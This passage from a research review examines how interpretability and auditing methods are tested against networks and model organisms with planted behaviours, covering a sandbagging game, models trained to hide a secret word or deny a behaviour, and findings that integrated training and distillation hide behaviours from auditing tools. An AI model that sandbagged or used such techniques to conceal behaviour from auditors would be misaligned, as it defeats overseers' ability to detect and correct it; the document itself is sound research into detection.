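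Every model in the 2025 game and AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so both can measure how often auditors find one, but not how often auditors report one in a model that has none. The AuditBench agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth is right. An auditor of an ordinary model would need to know how often such guesses are false alarms.

Some other tests do include models without a planted behaviour. *Diff Mining* describes a game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on certain tasks. The auditors examined two sandbagging models and three normal ones, and classified only one of the five correctly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares models that have a planted behaviour with controls that differ only in lacking it. Its method trains 3–25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour,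 which strengthens the behaviour more in models that already have it. The method distinguished the models with planted behaviours from the controls, and seven AuditBench models from the model they were fine-tuned from. However, the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour before running the test.

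## Is the planted mechanism the one the network uses?

Scoring a method against a known mechanism assumes that the planted mechanism is the correct description of the network. But the network might perform the task in some other way, or several descriptions might fit it equally well. In either case, a method could describe the network correctly and still get a lower score.

The risk that a network doesn't use its planted mechanism depends on what its makers fixed. A compiled network's program accurately describes its mechanism unless someone changes the weights afterwards, as Lindner and colleagues did when they compressed theirs. Interchange intervention training (IIT) fixes only the network's responses to the activation swaps used in training, so a component outside an INTERPBENCH circuit can still make a constant contribution to the answer.

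Training a model organism fixes only its behaviour. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their Pando models store the rule as a tree. A model could instead use a list of the field combinations that lead to "yes", or a form that nobody has thought of. The tree isn't even the only way to describe the behaviour, because trees that test the same fields in different orders can give the same answer to every input.

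### Two networks that compute the same function

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two networks that compute it, each with two hidden units:

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | A or B | A and not B |
| h₂ | A and B | B and not A |
| Output | h₁ and not h₂ | h₁ or h₂ |

In both networks, each input feeds both hidden units, and both hidden units feed the output. All six connections matter, so the reference circuit is the same for P and Q. A circuit discovery method could therefore get a perfect score on both without revealing how either one works.

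With inputs written as (A, B), the hidden values are:

| Input | h₁, h₂ in P | h₁, h₂ in Q | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Some interventions tell the networks apart and others don't:

| Intervention | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Copy h₁ from (1, 0) into (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
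| Copy both units from (1, 0) into (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Copy h₂ from (1, 0) into (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Copy h₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Set h₂ to zero on (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Set both units to zero on any input | 0 | 0 |

The copy in the third row gives different outputs in P and Q. P has the same hidden values on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so copying values between those inputs can't change its output. In Q, the copy lowers h₂ from 1 to 0 while h₁ stays at 0, and the output falls to 0. There are 24 ways to copy one unit's value between two different inputs, and 12 of them give different outputs in P and Q. Copying both units never gives different outputs, because both networks then output the source input's answer.

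A single network can also fit both formulas. Suppose its two hidden units take three values each, and it outputs 1 if their sum is above some cutoff between 1 and 3:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We could read h₁ > 0 as "A or B" and h₂ = 0 as "A and B", which gives P's formula. Or we could read h₁ = 2 as "A and not B" and h₂ = 2 as "B and not A", which gives Q's formula. Both readings are correct on all four inputs.

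Swaps show that neither reading is fully right. Copying h₁ from (0, 1) into (0, 0) makes both units 1, for a sum of 2. P's formula predicts an output of 1 and Q's predicts 0. Copying h₁ from (0, 0) into (0, 1) makes the units 0 and 2, again a sum of 2, but P's formula now predicts 0 and Q's predicts 1. The network's output depends only on the sum, so it must be the same both times, and each formula gets one of the two swaps wrong. If the makers had planted P's formula and checked it only on ordinary inputs, their answer key would be wrong and the check would not have revealed the error.

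### How many explanations can one network have?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation leave only one candidate, a property they call identifiability. They trained a network to compute XOR. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which makes it small enough to list every possible circuit.

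Researchers deleted everything outside each circuit and checked whether the circuit still gave the right answers. 85 circuits did so perfectly. The researchers then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into those that represent 0 and those that represent 1. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its computation, for a total of about 45,500.

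They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that implement them. They counted only matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy and found 159, including some for each formula. They list 56 formulas for XOR in total, so searching for all of them might have turned up more matches.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logic gates and varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. As the width increased, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for given formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

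Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations each, at least up to four gates, so spare capacity may be part of the cause. The problem also occurs outside logic gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers, which have three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals partly reflect how Méloux and colleagues count. They count two circuits separately even if they differ by one harmless connection, and they count one formula twice if it is implemented in two places. The circuit test is also lenient, because it does not measure whether the deleted parts affect the full network. Strict IIT penalises such effects, so networks trained with it may have fewer rival explanations.

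The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a test based on swaps. The main INTERPBENCH networks passed the same kind of test for their intended programs, but another program might pass it too. If one does, a method would be marked wrong for reporting it.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations of a single network, but in language models, circuits that look different may be interchangeable parts of one explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target.

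The researchers grouped the words into four bands by how common they were in the models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each condition and model, with newly sampled prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. Someone comparing only the circuits' edges might have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

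Makou and colleagues tested this by running each circuit on words from the other bands. Edges that ACDC had found in only one band improved performance on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands gave further evidence that the models process the bands in the same way. The researchers call the misleading differences between circuits phantom specialization.

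ACDC also found different circuits when rerun on the same band. When two edges are redundant, small differences in the prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps. Makou and colleagues suggest that the method samples from a class of equally valid circuits. A benchmark that used only one of these circuits as its reference would penalise a method for returning another.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists unless the tests could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The tests then detected the difference in both structure and function. This is a good use of networks with known mechanisms because it checks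 whether the tests can detect a difference that is known to exist.

The evidence from Pythia supports "no detectable difference between the circuits" better than it supports the single mechanism in the paper's title. The transfer test could miss accuracy advantages smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The circuits also do not distinguish between token positions or between features inside a component, so the models could treat rare words differently at those levels.

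### When the network ignores the planted cue

The same objection arose earlier in research on graph neural networks, which classify graphs (nodes connected by edges), such as molecules, or individual nodes within them. To test explanation methods, researchers often generate random graphs and attach a small pattern, called a motif, that determines the correct label. A method scores well if it highlights the motif. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) argues that the trained network may not use the motif. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes this argument in detail.

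Suppose graphs in class 0 contain motif A and graphs in class 1 contain motif B. A network can answer "class 0" by default and switch to "class 1" when it detects B, without ever using A. A correct explanation of a "class 0" answer would not highlight A, but the benchmark would score it as wrong.

A network may also need only part of a motif to recognise it. One common motif is a five-node "house", a square with a triangle on top. If triangles never occur elsewhere in the data, a network could recognise houses by the triangle alone. A method that highlighted the triangle would be right about the network but would find only three of the five nodes in the answer key.

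A faulty benchmark can also reward a bad method. If the motif always surrounds the node being classified, highlighting the nearest nodes will score well, whatever the network does. If the network hasn't learned the task properly, a method may fail to find the motif because the network doesn't use it. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also says that a planted explanation is the wrong answer key when the network relies on something else, and presents a generator of artificial graphs meant to avoid these problems.

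Faber and colleagues still favored testing against known answers, because the usual alternative can fail. That alternative is to remove the highlighted part of a graph and check whether the network's answer changes. If either of two motifs is enough for a "yes" and a graph contains both, removing one doesn't change the answer, even though the network uses both. Faber and colleagues therefore recommended better artificial data and built three new benchmarks. According to Chaszczewicz, no explanation method did well on all three.

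Some evidence suggests that the older benchmarks were still useful for ranking methods. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanations both on how well they matched the planted motif and on whether they were necessary and sufficient for the network's answer. On three datasets, the two scores were highly correlated. This gives some support to the benchmarks' rankings of methods on those datasets, but it doesn't show that the motif is the correct explanation. Faber and colleagues pointed out that tests of necessity can also fail when a graph contains redundant evidence.

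### Repairing the answer key

Makers can intervene to check whether a network uses the mechanism they planted. If the network still answers "class 0" after they remove motif A from a graph, the answer key shouldn't include A. They can also make the network need the planted cue, as Zhou and colleagues did by scrambling the labels of their bird photos. Swapping values inside a network can show whether it uses formula P, formula Q or neither.

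These checks cover only the interventions that the makers try, and the result can depend on whether they swap values or set them to zero, as it did in INTERPBENCH. Testing only the intended program also doesn't show whether other programs would pass. Makers could test a few alternatives with the same swaps, which would at least show whether the test can reject them. For XOR, they could test Q's formula on a network built to implement P's.

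Another remedy is to score methods up to equivalence, which means accepting any answer that gives the same results as the key on an agreed set of tests. P's and Q's formulas are equivalent if the tests use only ordinary inputs, so a method that reports either is right, but only one formula is correct if the tests include swaps of single units. The benchmark's makers therefore have to choose the tests before they can define a correct answer.

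A benchmark can allow for methods that return a different but equally valid circuit. For example, it could run a discovery method several times, keep the edges that appear in most runs, and not penalise methods for the others. Makou and colleagues recommend combining runs this way to find stable structure. Pando's score for identifying the right input fields already allows for some differences, because it does not depend on the order in which a tree tests the fields.

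A test that only requires matching the network's output is too lenient, because a method can pass it by predicting behaviour without finding the mechanism. The choice of standard can also change a score greatly, as it did for Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler. Listing every equivalent circuit in a large network is impossible in practice, so even a benchmark that accepts equivalent circuits may reject some valid answers.

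Whether the leniency matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that one could pragmatically accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. The two formulas are equally good for someone who only wants to predict XOR, but not for someone who plans to switch off h₂, because doing so changes P's output on the input (1, 1) and leaves Q's unchanged.

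Some disagreements disappear once the makers state which level of description they are grading. "Both inputs affect the answer" is true of both P and Q, as is any list of their connections, but "h₂ detects that both inputs are 1" is true only of P. An answer key that only lists components can't settle a claim like that.

The level matters for circuits in language models too. Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level tests, which keep only the edges a method selected, from source-level tests, which keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the method selected any of them. Circuits appeared up to 85 percentage points more accurate in source-level tests. Geng and colleagues' reference circuits for INTERPBENCH also keep every outgoing edge, so their scores are weak evidence about individual edges. Stating the level keeps readers from treating source-level scores as strong evidence about individual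 edges, but it doesn't show that the key is right at that level.

### What should authors disclose?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a rule borrowed from economics for interpretability papers that make causal claims. Authors should say that the claim is causal, explain what kind of evidence identifies the cause, list the assumptions the claim depends on, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

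Lin and Liu argue that a high faithfulness score validates a circuit but identifies the mechanism only under further assumptions. For activation patching, they list three: the circuit includes all the causal pathways, the intervention does not activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the output measure captures the property of interest. For sparse autoencoders, the assumptions include that the learned directions are the model's true features and that those features can't be divided into simpler ones.

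In an audit of ten papers, none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two. The ten papers were chosen deliberately, so these counts don't show how common the problem is. A second audit covered 30 papers, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell what the main text contained. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. The proposal doesn't depend on these numbers.

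The same rule would be useful for testbeds, since an answer key is also a claim about what causes a network's output. For a network trained with Strict IIT, the makers could state that the key covers whole components, that the evidence for it comes from swaps between inputs for one task, and that they assume no other program passes the same swaps. For a Pando model, they would claim that the answers depend only on the listed fields. They could test this by changing the unlisted fields and checking that the answer stays the same, without assuming anything about how the model stores the rule.

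## Do results on a testbed carry over to ordinary models?

With a correct answer key, researchers know how well a method did on a testbed. To expect similar results on other models, they also need reason to think that the score doesn't depend on how the makers built the testbed. The best evidence about this comes from model organisms, because researchers can train the same behaviour into a language model in several ways and compare the method's scores. The scores vary a great deal, even between models that show the behaviour equally often.

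### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning an already trained language model on many texts about one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this fine-tuning leaves a trace in the model's activations even when it processes unrelated text.

The study covered 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six had trained on harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

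The researchers ran each organism and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated text. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated the average difference in activations at the middle layer:

δ_j = E[ h_j(organism) − h_j(original) ].

They converted these vectors into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a short prompt and records which tokens the model predicts. Between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic. The researchers also added the vectors to an organism's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model wrote about cake-baking methods instead.

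An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each organism's training was about. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the broad topic.

| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
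| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the organism with the model as it was before chat training, so the trace of the narrow training was strong enough to detect despite the changes from chat training.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its training loss by always leaning towards baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activation that lies along δ with the original model's value:

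h_new = P h(original) + (I − P) h(organism), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

For example, suppose δ points along the first of two axes. If the organism's activation is (5, 2) and the original's is (1, 3), the new activation is (1, 2). This replacement made the organisms worse at predicting their training documents. In two of the three models tested, it also made them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is overfitting. The result for the third was unclear.

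Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. A method that does well on narrowly trained model organisms may therefore rely on a signal that ordinary models lack. But chat training has no single topic for a method to identify, so this comparison doesn't show how easily a method could detect one unwanted behaviour in a broadly trained model.

Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces. The researchers kept the 40,000 documents about false facts and added up to 80,000 passages of web text. Adding just 4,000 passages weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 passages the agent's average grade was no longer above 2 for any model. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

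### One behaviour, seven training methods

A model that shows a behaviour less often may be harder to interpret for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount of training data and the learning rate so that models trained in different ways would show the same behaviour about equally often. They trained 61 model organisms from two one-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The three behaviours were believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions.

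Six of the seven training methods fine-tune a finished model on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. A preference pair contains a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The seventh method, integrated training, repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with about 378,000 preference pairs, of which the researchers had altered or added less than 2.5%. The model therefore learns the behaviour alongside everything else this stage teaches.

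The researchers used four readout methods to compare the organism with the model it came from: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. For oracles and steering, a language model that hadn't been told the behaviour had to guess it from the output. For the two lenses, a judge that had been told the behaviour picked out the relevant tokens.

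This table shows the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models at the last two layers. The score is the average total probability of submarine-related words among the lens's top 100 tokens.

| Training method | Responses showing the behaviour | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
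| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, and the model with the lowest score shows the behaviour most often. The choice of layer also matters, because the model trained on unmixed transcripts is the easiest to read at the last layer and the hardest at the layer before it. The table leaves out the two models trained on documents, which the researchers excluded because an investigator could partly guess the behaviour from the models' ordinary answers.

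Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest score with oracles and steering for essentially every behaviour and both base models. The logit lens did not always follow this pattern. For the Italian food behaviour, the integrated model had the highest score in the researchers' table, but that score came from a middle layer whose readings they consider no better than noise.

Distillation hid the behaviours even more effectively. The researchers trained 96 "student" models on transcripts written by existing organisms or by ordinary models instructed to show the behaviour. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher. Oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1% in organisms trained directly. The rate was 28.9% when the teacher had been trained on transcripts, 21.7% when it had been trained on documents,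 and 5.6% when it had been trained with DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style, which leaves a signature in the teacher but doesn't reach the student, because the student is trained only on the teacher's own responses. They did not test this explanation.

Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons on OLMo, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that mixing reliably weakens traces, possibly because models need more training to reach the same strength of behaviour when other data dilutes the examples. For the cake behaviour, DPO used 13,504 examples with mixing, about half of them relevant, compared with 2,688 without it. The extra examples may have restored some of the trace that mixing removes.

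The ranking of training methods also differed between behaviours and, for the cake behaviour, between OLMo and Gemma. Models trained on a new dataset for the submarine behaviour, written by a language model, were harder to read, although they showed the behaviour about as strongly. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed little, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences between methods. But those models were already hard to read, which left less room for variation.

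The strongest results also depended on having the original model for comparison. Auditors of an ordinary model may have no version that lacks the behaviour, so they may do worse than even the average scores suggest. But the tested models were very small and had harmless quirks, and nobody has repeated the full comparison on large models or dangerous behaviours.

### Damage from fine-tuning

Model organisms can also differ from ordinary models because fine-tuning has damaged them. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 of the Pando models, which decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. They selected models that Zhong and colleagues had trained to give no explanation, then used DPO to train a second set with the same rules.

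They compared both sets with the original Gemma model. MT-Bench measures how well a model answers questions in conversation, and the released Pando models scored 85.7% as high as the original. To measure how natural a model's reasoning was, the researchers showed a judge some solutions to maths problems by the organism and the original, then asked which of the two had written another solution. If the judge is right a fraction d of the time, the naturalness score is

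2(1 − d).

A judge that can only guess is right half the time, which gives a score of 100%. The released models scored 46.7%, so the judge recognised their reasoning about 77% of the time. The retrained models averaged about 94% on MT-Bench and 88% on naturalness, and they still followed their rules at least 95% of the time.

The damage can affect an audit directly. When the researchers asked one released model to explain its decision, it gave no reason, because it had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no". A more capable model might have given the auditor a useful clue.

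Wang, Bau and Wallace then ran nine of Pando's methods, including two baselines, on both sets of models. For each method, they tested whether changes in the models' health, meaning their capabilities and naturalness, predicted changes in how well an auditor could infer the rule. With the logit lens, four measures of health explained 25% of the variation in those changes beyond what the rule's complexity explained. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had improved most.

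This result concerns which models improved more than others. It could hold even if there was no improvement on average, so it doesn't show that retraining made the logit lens useful. Circuit tracing was the only other method with a link that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and that link lost significance in some tests that left out a single model. Results for an individual model can also vary a lot between runs. In five runs on one model with the same gradient-based tool, the auditor's accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. To reduce the effect of this variation, the researchers repeated every audit five times and discarded the best and worst results.

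A similar pattern appeared across 19 of the OLMo organisms from the seven-method comparison. The logit lens recovered more about the behaviour in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76), conversational ability (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). However, 19 models divided among three behaviours is a small sample, and all these results are correlations.

### Does failure on a testbed predict failure elsewhere?

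INTERPBENCH and Pando argue that if a method fails on their easy cases, it should do no better on harder ones. SynthSAEBench makes a narrower version of this argument.

This reasoning works only if the testbed is at least as easy as the ordinary model in every respect that matters to the method. Suppose a method needs a strong signal and reliable gradients. It may fail on a small network that has a strong signal but misleading gradients, then succeed on a larger network where the signal is weaker but the gradients are reliable. Each testbed is easier than a language model in some ways, but may be harder in others:

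| Testbed | Why it should be easier | Why it might be harder for some methods |
|---|---|---|
| INTERPBENCH | Small networks, each with one task | Very small gradients |
| SynthSAEBench | Every feature is a single direction | The makers may have chosen more overlap or correlation between features than real models have |
| Pando | Short rules about ten named fields | Fine-tuning has damaged the released models |
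| Narrowly trained organisms | Readable traces of the training topic | Some have trained to deny the behaviour |

INTERPBENCH's models have small gradients, which Strict IIT may cause, and these may make edge attribution patching look worse than it would on ordinary models. ACDC doesn't use gradients, so the argument that its results carry over is stronger. But ACDC can also score lower for returning a valid circuit that differs from the reference, and a lower score for that reason doesn't predict failure on any model.

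Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's narrower claim is better supported. They argue that features that aren't directions can't be the only reason SAEs fail on language models. But an SAE won't necessarily score lower on a language model than on SynthSAEBench, because real features might overlap less, or occur together less often, than those in the benchmark.

Pando's retraining experiment suggests that the logit lens's results depend on the models' health. The logit lens added nothing to the auditor's accuracy on the released models, but that failure is now weaker evidence about undamaged models than it first appeared. The experiment gives no similar evidence for SAEs, because changes in health didn't reliably predict changes in how well the SAE method worked.

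If one method fails on a testbed and another succeeds, the success can rule out some excuses for the failure. Gradient-based tools improved the auditor's predictions on Pando, and simple classifiers could detect SynthSAEBench's features accurately, so the activations or gradients contained useful information. But the methods that failed may need that information in a different form. Even where a gradient method succeeds, the logit lens could fail without being a bad method.

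Because narrow training leaves readable traces, a method that succeeds on a narrowly trained organism may have detected only the training topic. Failure is more informative, since the trace should have made the method's task easier. Szablewski and colleagues tried SAEs on 12 Gemma organisms, using prompts unrelated to the behaviour and comparing each organism with its original model. By their main measure, only one organism scored above the noise level, and only slightly. This is fairly good evidence against that use of SAEs on small models, though the researchers tested only one set of SAE features, from a single layer.

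Failure on a distilled student is harder to interpret, because distillation removes signals that help oracles and may remove more of them than ordinary training would. Nobody knows whether a behaviour learned in ordinary training would be easier or harder to read than the same behaviour in a student.

Researchers can test whether a suspected difference matters by changing it and running the method again, as Wang, Bau and Wallace did with the Pando models. If a method scores the same on less damaged models, damage probably wasn't the cause of its failure. The same approach could work for INTERPBENCH if someone found a way to train its networks without making their gradients so small.

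### Are more realistic models harder to interpret?

Two of the findings above seem to conflict. Integrated training, which is closer to how an ordinary model learns, usually made behaviours harder to detect. But organisms that stayed closer to their original model were easier to read with the logit lens, and integrated training uses DPO, which tends to preserve a model's capabilities better than training on transcripts or documents does.

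Part of the explanation is that the findings concern different readout methods. The result for integrated training is most consistent for oracles and steering, while the correlations with health are for the logit lens. There is no reason to expect a change in training to affect all readouts in the same way.

Integrated training and the health measures also concern different kinds of realism. Integrated training makes how the model acquires the behaviour more realistic, while the health measures describe what the finished model can do. A model can keep its general knowledge and still have a behaviour that is hard to interpret. The correlation across 19 organisms can hold even if the three integrated ones are exceptions.

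The choice of layer could also matter. In the submarine results above, all three DPO models scored higher than both transcript models at the second-to-last layer, as we would expect if healthier models are easier to read. At the last layer, however, the model trained on unmixed transcripts scored far higher than any other.

A larger experiment casts doubt on any general link between health and readability. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases when answering multiple-choice medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They kept 163 models that showed the bias often enough when the patient belonged to the relevant group and seldom enough otherwise. They then measured what share of the tokens from the Jacobian lens were relevant to the bias. The table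 shows how this share correlated with three measures of the model's abilities:

| Bias | General knowledge | Conversation | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.32 | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Gender | +0.11 | −0.40 | +0.01 |
| Age | −0.27 | −0.49 | −0.33 |

All three correlations for race remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so healthier models were easier to read for racial bias. The negative correlations with conversational ability for gender and age also remained significant, so the relationship was partly reversed for those two biases.

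The type of bias also made a large difference to audits without white-box tools. When a model chose the biased answer, its written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age 9%. An auditing agent found the race bias easiest to identify and the age bias hardest. White-box tools helped on average with race, but steering towards honesty made the age audits worse. In one audit, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium, and the agent spent the rest of the audit on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium without ever testing the patient's age.

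Both original findings can therefore be true of the models and methods tested. In one-billion-parameter models, oracles and steering often failed to detect behaviours introduced through integrated training and distillation. In two collections of model organisms, the logit lens did better on healthier models. Neither result supports a general rule about whether realistic models are harder or easier to interpret, and the medical models are evidence against such a rule.

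### What should a realistic testbed look like?

A model organism should show the planted behaviour when triggered and not otherwise. Wang, Bau and Wallace measure this with two sets of prompts that differ only in whether the trigger is present. For the age bias, they require the biased answer in at least 60% of cases with a young patient and no more than 30% of similar cases without one. The original Llama model gave that answer in about 30% and 23% respectively. They also check that the organism has kept its knowledge and conversational ability, that its reasoning reads like the original's, and that its activations on unrelated text don't reveal the planted behaviour.

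These aims can conflict, because a remedy for one kind of artefact can create another. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, provided the model still learns the behaviour, because this reduces traces in the activations. But mixing in chat data made the medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The models had picked up its formatting and style, such as bullet points. Their activations had shown almost no trace of the bias even without mixing, so there was little to gain. A small sample of Pando models trained with web text mixed in scored about 37% below the original Gemma model on MT-Bench, while similar models trained without it scored 10 to 15% below.

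Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest averaging the organism's weights with the original's instead:

W = (1 − q) W(original) + q W(organism).

Setting q = 1 gives the trained organism, and q = 0 gives the original model. In one model with the age bias, the bias appeared about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but it fell below the researchers' threshold at q = 0.6. Lowering q raised medical accuracy from 82% of the original model's level to as much as 97%. Across all three biases, this method gave the best average scores for capability and naturalness.

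Using the original model as the standard assumes that a realistic organism would stay close to it, but a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may come with other changes that such an organism would lack. The researchers also acknowledge that people could optimise organisms for these measures without making them more realistic in other ways.

No single organism can settle these questions, so Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on organisms made in many ways, including distilled ones, and reporting how strongly each organism shows the behaviour. If a method works on only some of the organisms with a given behaviour, an auditor who gets a negative result on an unfamiliar model should consider that the model may have learned the behaviour in a way the method can't detect.

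## What does agreement between methods show when nobody knows the answer?

An auditor of an ordinary model does not know its mechanism, but can apply several methods and check whether the results agree. Scientists in other fields often do this, and philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods lead to it.

### The argument from coincidence

Mathematical models in ecology leave out so much that their conclusions may come from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) therefore recommended studying the same question with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models lead to similar conclusions, those conclusions probably don't depend on the details of any one model.

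For example, three models supported the idea that species in an uncertain environment evolve to cope with a wider range of conditions. One model had two separate environments, another had a continuous range of them, and the third included a simple form of inheritance. Levins contrasts this with the fragile conclusion that populations able to grow faster are smaller on average. Two models lead to it, but in both, fast-growing populations also shrink faster when they get too large, which may not be true of real species. Adding outside predation to the simpler model can reverse the result.

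Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extends the idea to instruments, experiments and theories. He also explains why several short arguments can be more reliable than one long one. If each step independently goes wrong with probability p, an m-step argument is sound with probability (1 − p)^m. With a 5% chance of error per step, a ten-step argument is sound only about 60% of the time. But if n independent arguments each fail with probability q, they all fail with probability q^n, so three such ten-step arguments would all fail only about 6% of the time.

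The best-known example comes from the chapter "Microscopes" in Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Electron microscopes show small dots in blood platelets, and Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the dots were artefacts of the microscope. He mounted slices of platelets on a tiny grid with labelled squares so that he could find the same spot again under a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared there in the same arrangement. Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both instruments kept producing the same false pattern, because one sends electrons through the specimen and the other detects light that the specimen re-emits.

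All these arguments require that the methods don't make the same mistakes. Wimsatt describes a case in which they did. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection (natural selection between groups of organisms), and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Experiments on flour beetles then showed a strong effect. Each model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, all of which made group selection look weaker. Some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection, so the bias didn't come from wanting a particular answer.

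### How much should agreement raise our confidence?

Wimsatt's formula gives the chance that every method fails. To judge a component that two methods have both flagged, we also need to know how many components belong to the mechanism. Suppose 100 of a network's 1,000 components belong to the mechanism, so each component has a prior probability of 0.1 of belonging. Each method flags 80% of the components that belong and 20% of those that don't.

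One method then flags 80 true components and 180 false ones. The probability that a flagged component belongs is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

If a second method errs independently, it flags 80% of the 80 true components, which is 64, and 20% of the 180 false ones, which is 36. The probability for a component with both flags is

(0.1 × 0.8²) / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²) = 0.064 / 0.1 = 0.64.

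If the methods always make the same errors, the second one flags the same 260 components as the first, so their agreement leaves the probability at 80/260, or 0.31.

Two methods are independent here if, among components that belong to the mechanism, knowing whether one method flagged a component doesn't help predict whether the other did, and the same is true among components that don't belong. Two good independent methods will still agree often, because both tend to find the true components.

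Most real pairs of methods probably fall between the two extremes. The table adds two cases. In one, the second method copies the first method half the time and is otherwise independent. In the other, the methods have the same false alarms but miss different true components.

| Relation between the methods | True components with both flags | False components with both flags | Probability that a component with both flags belongs |
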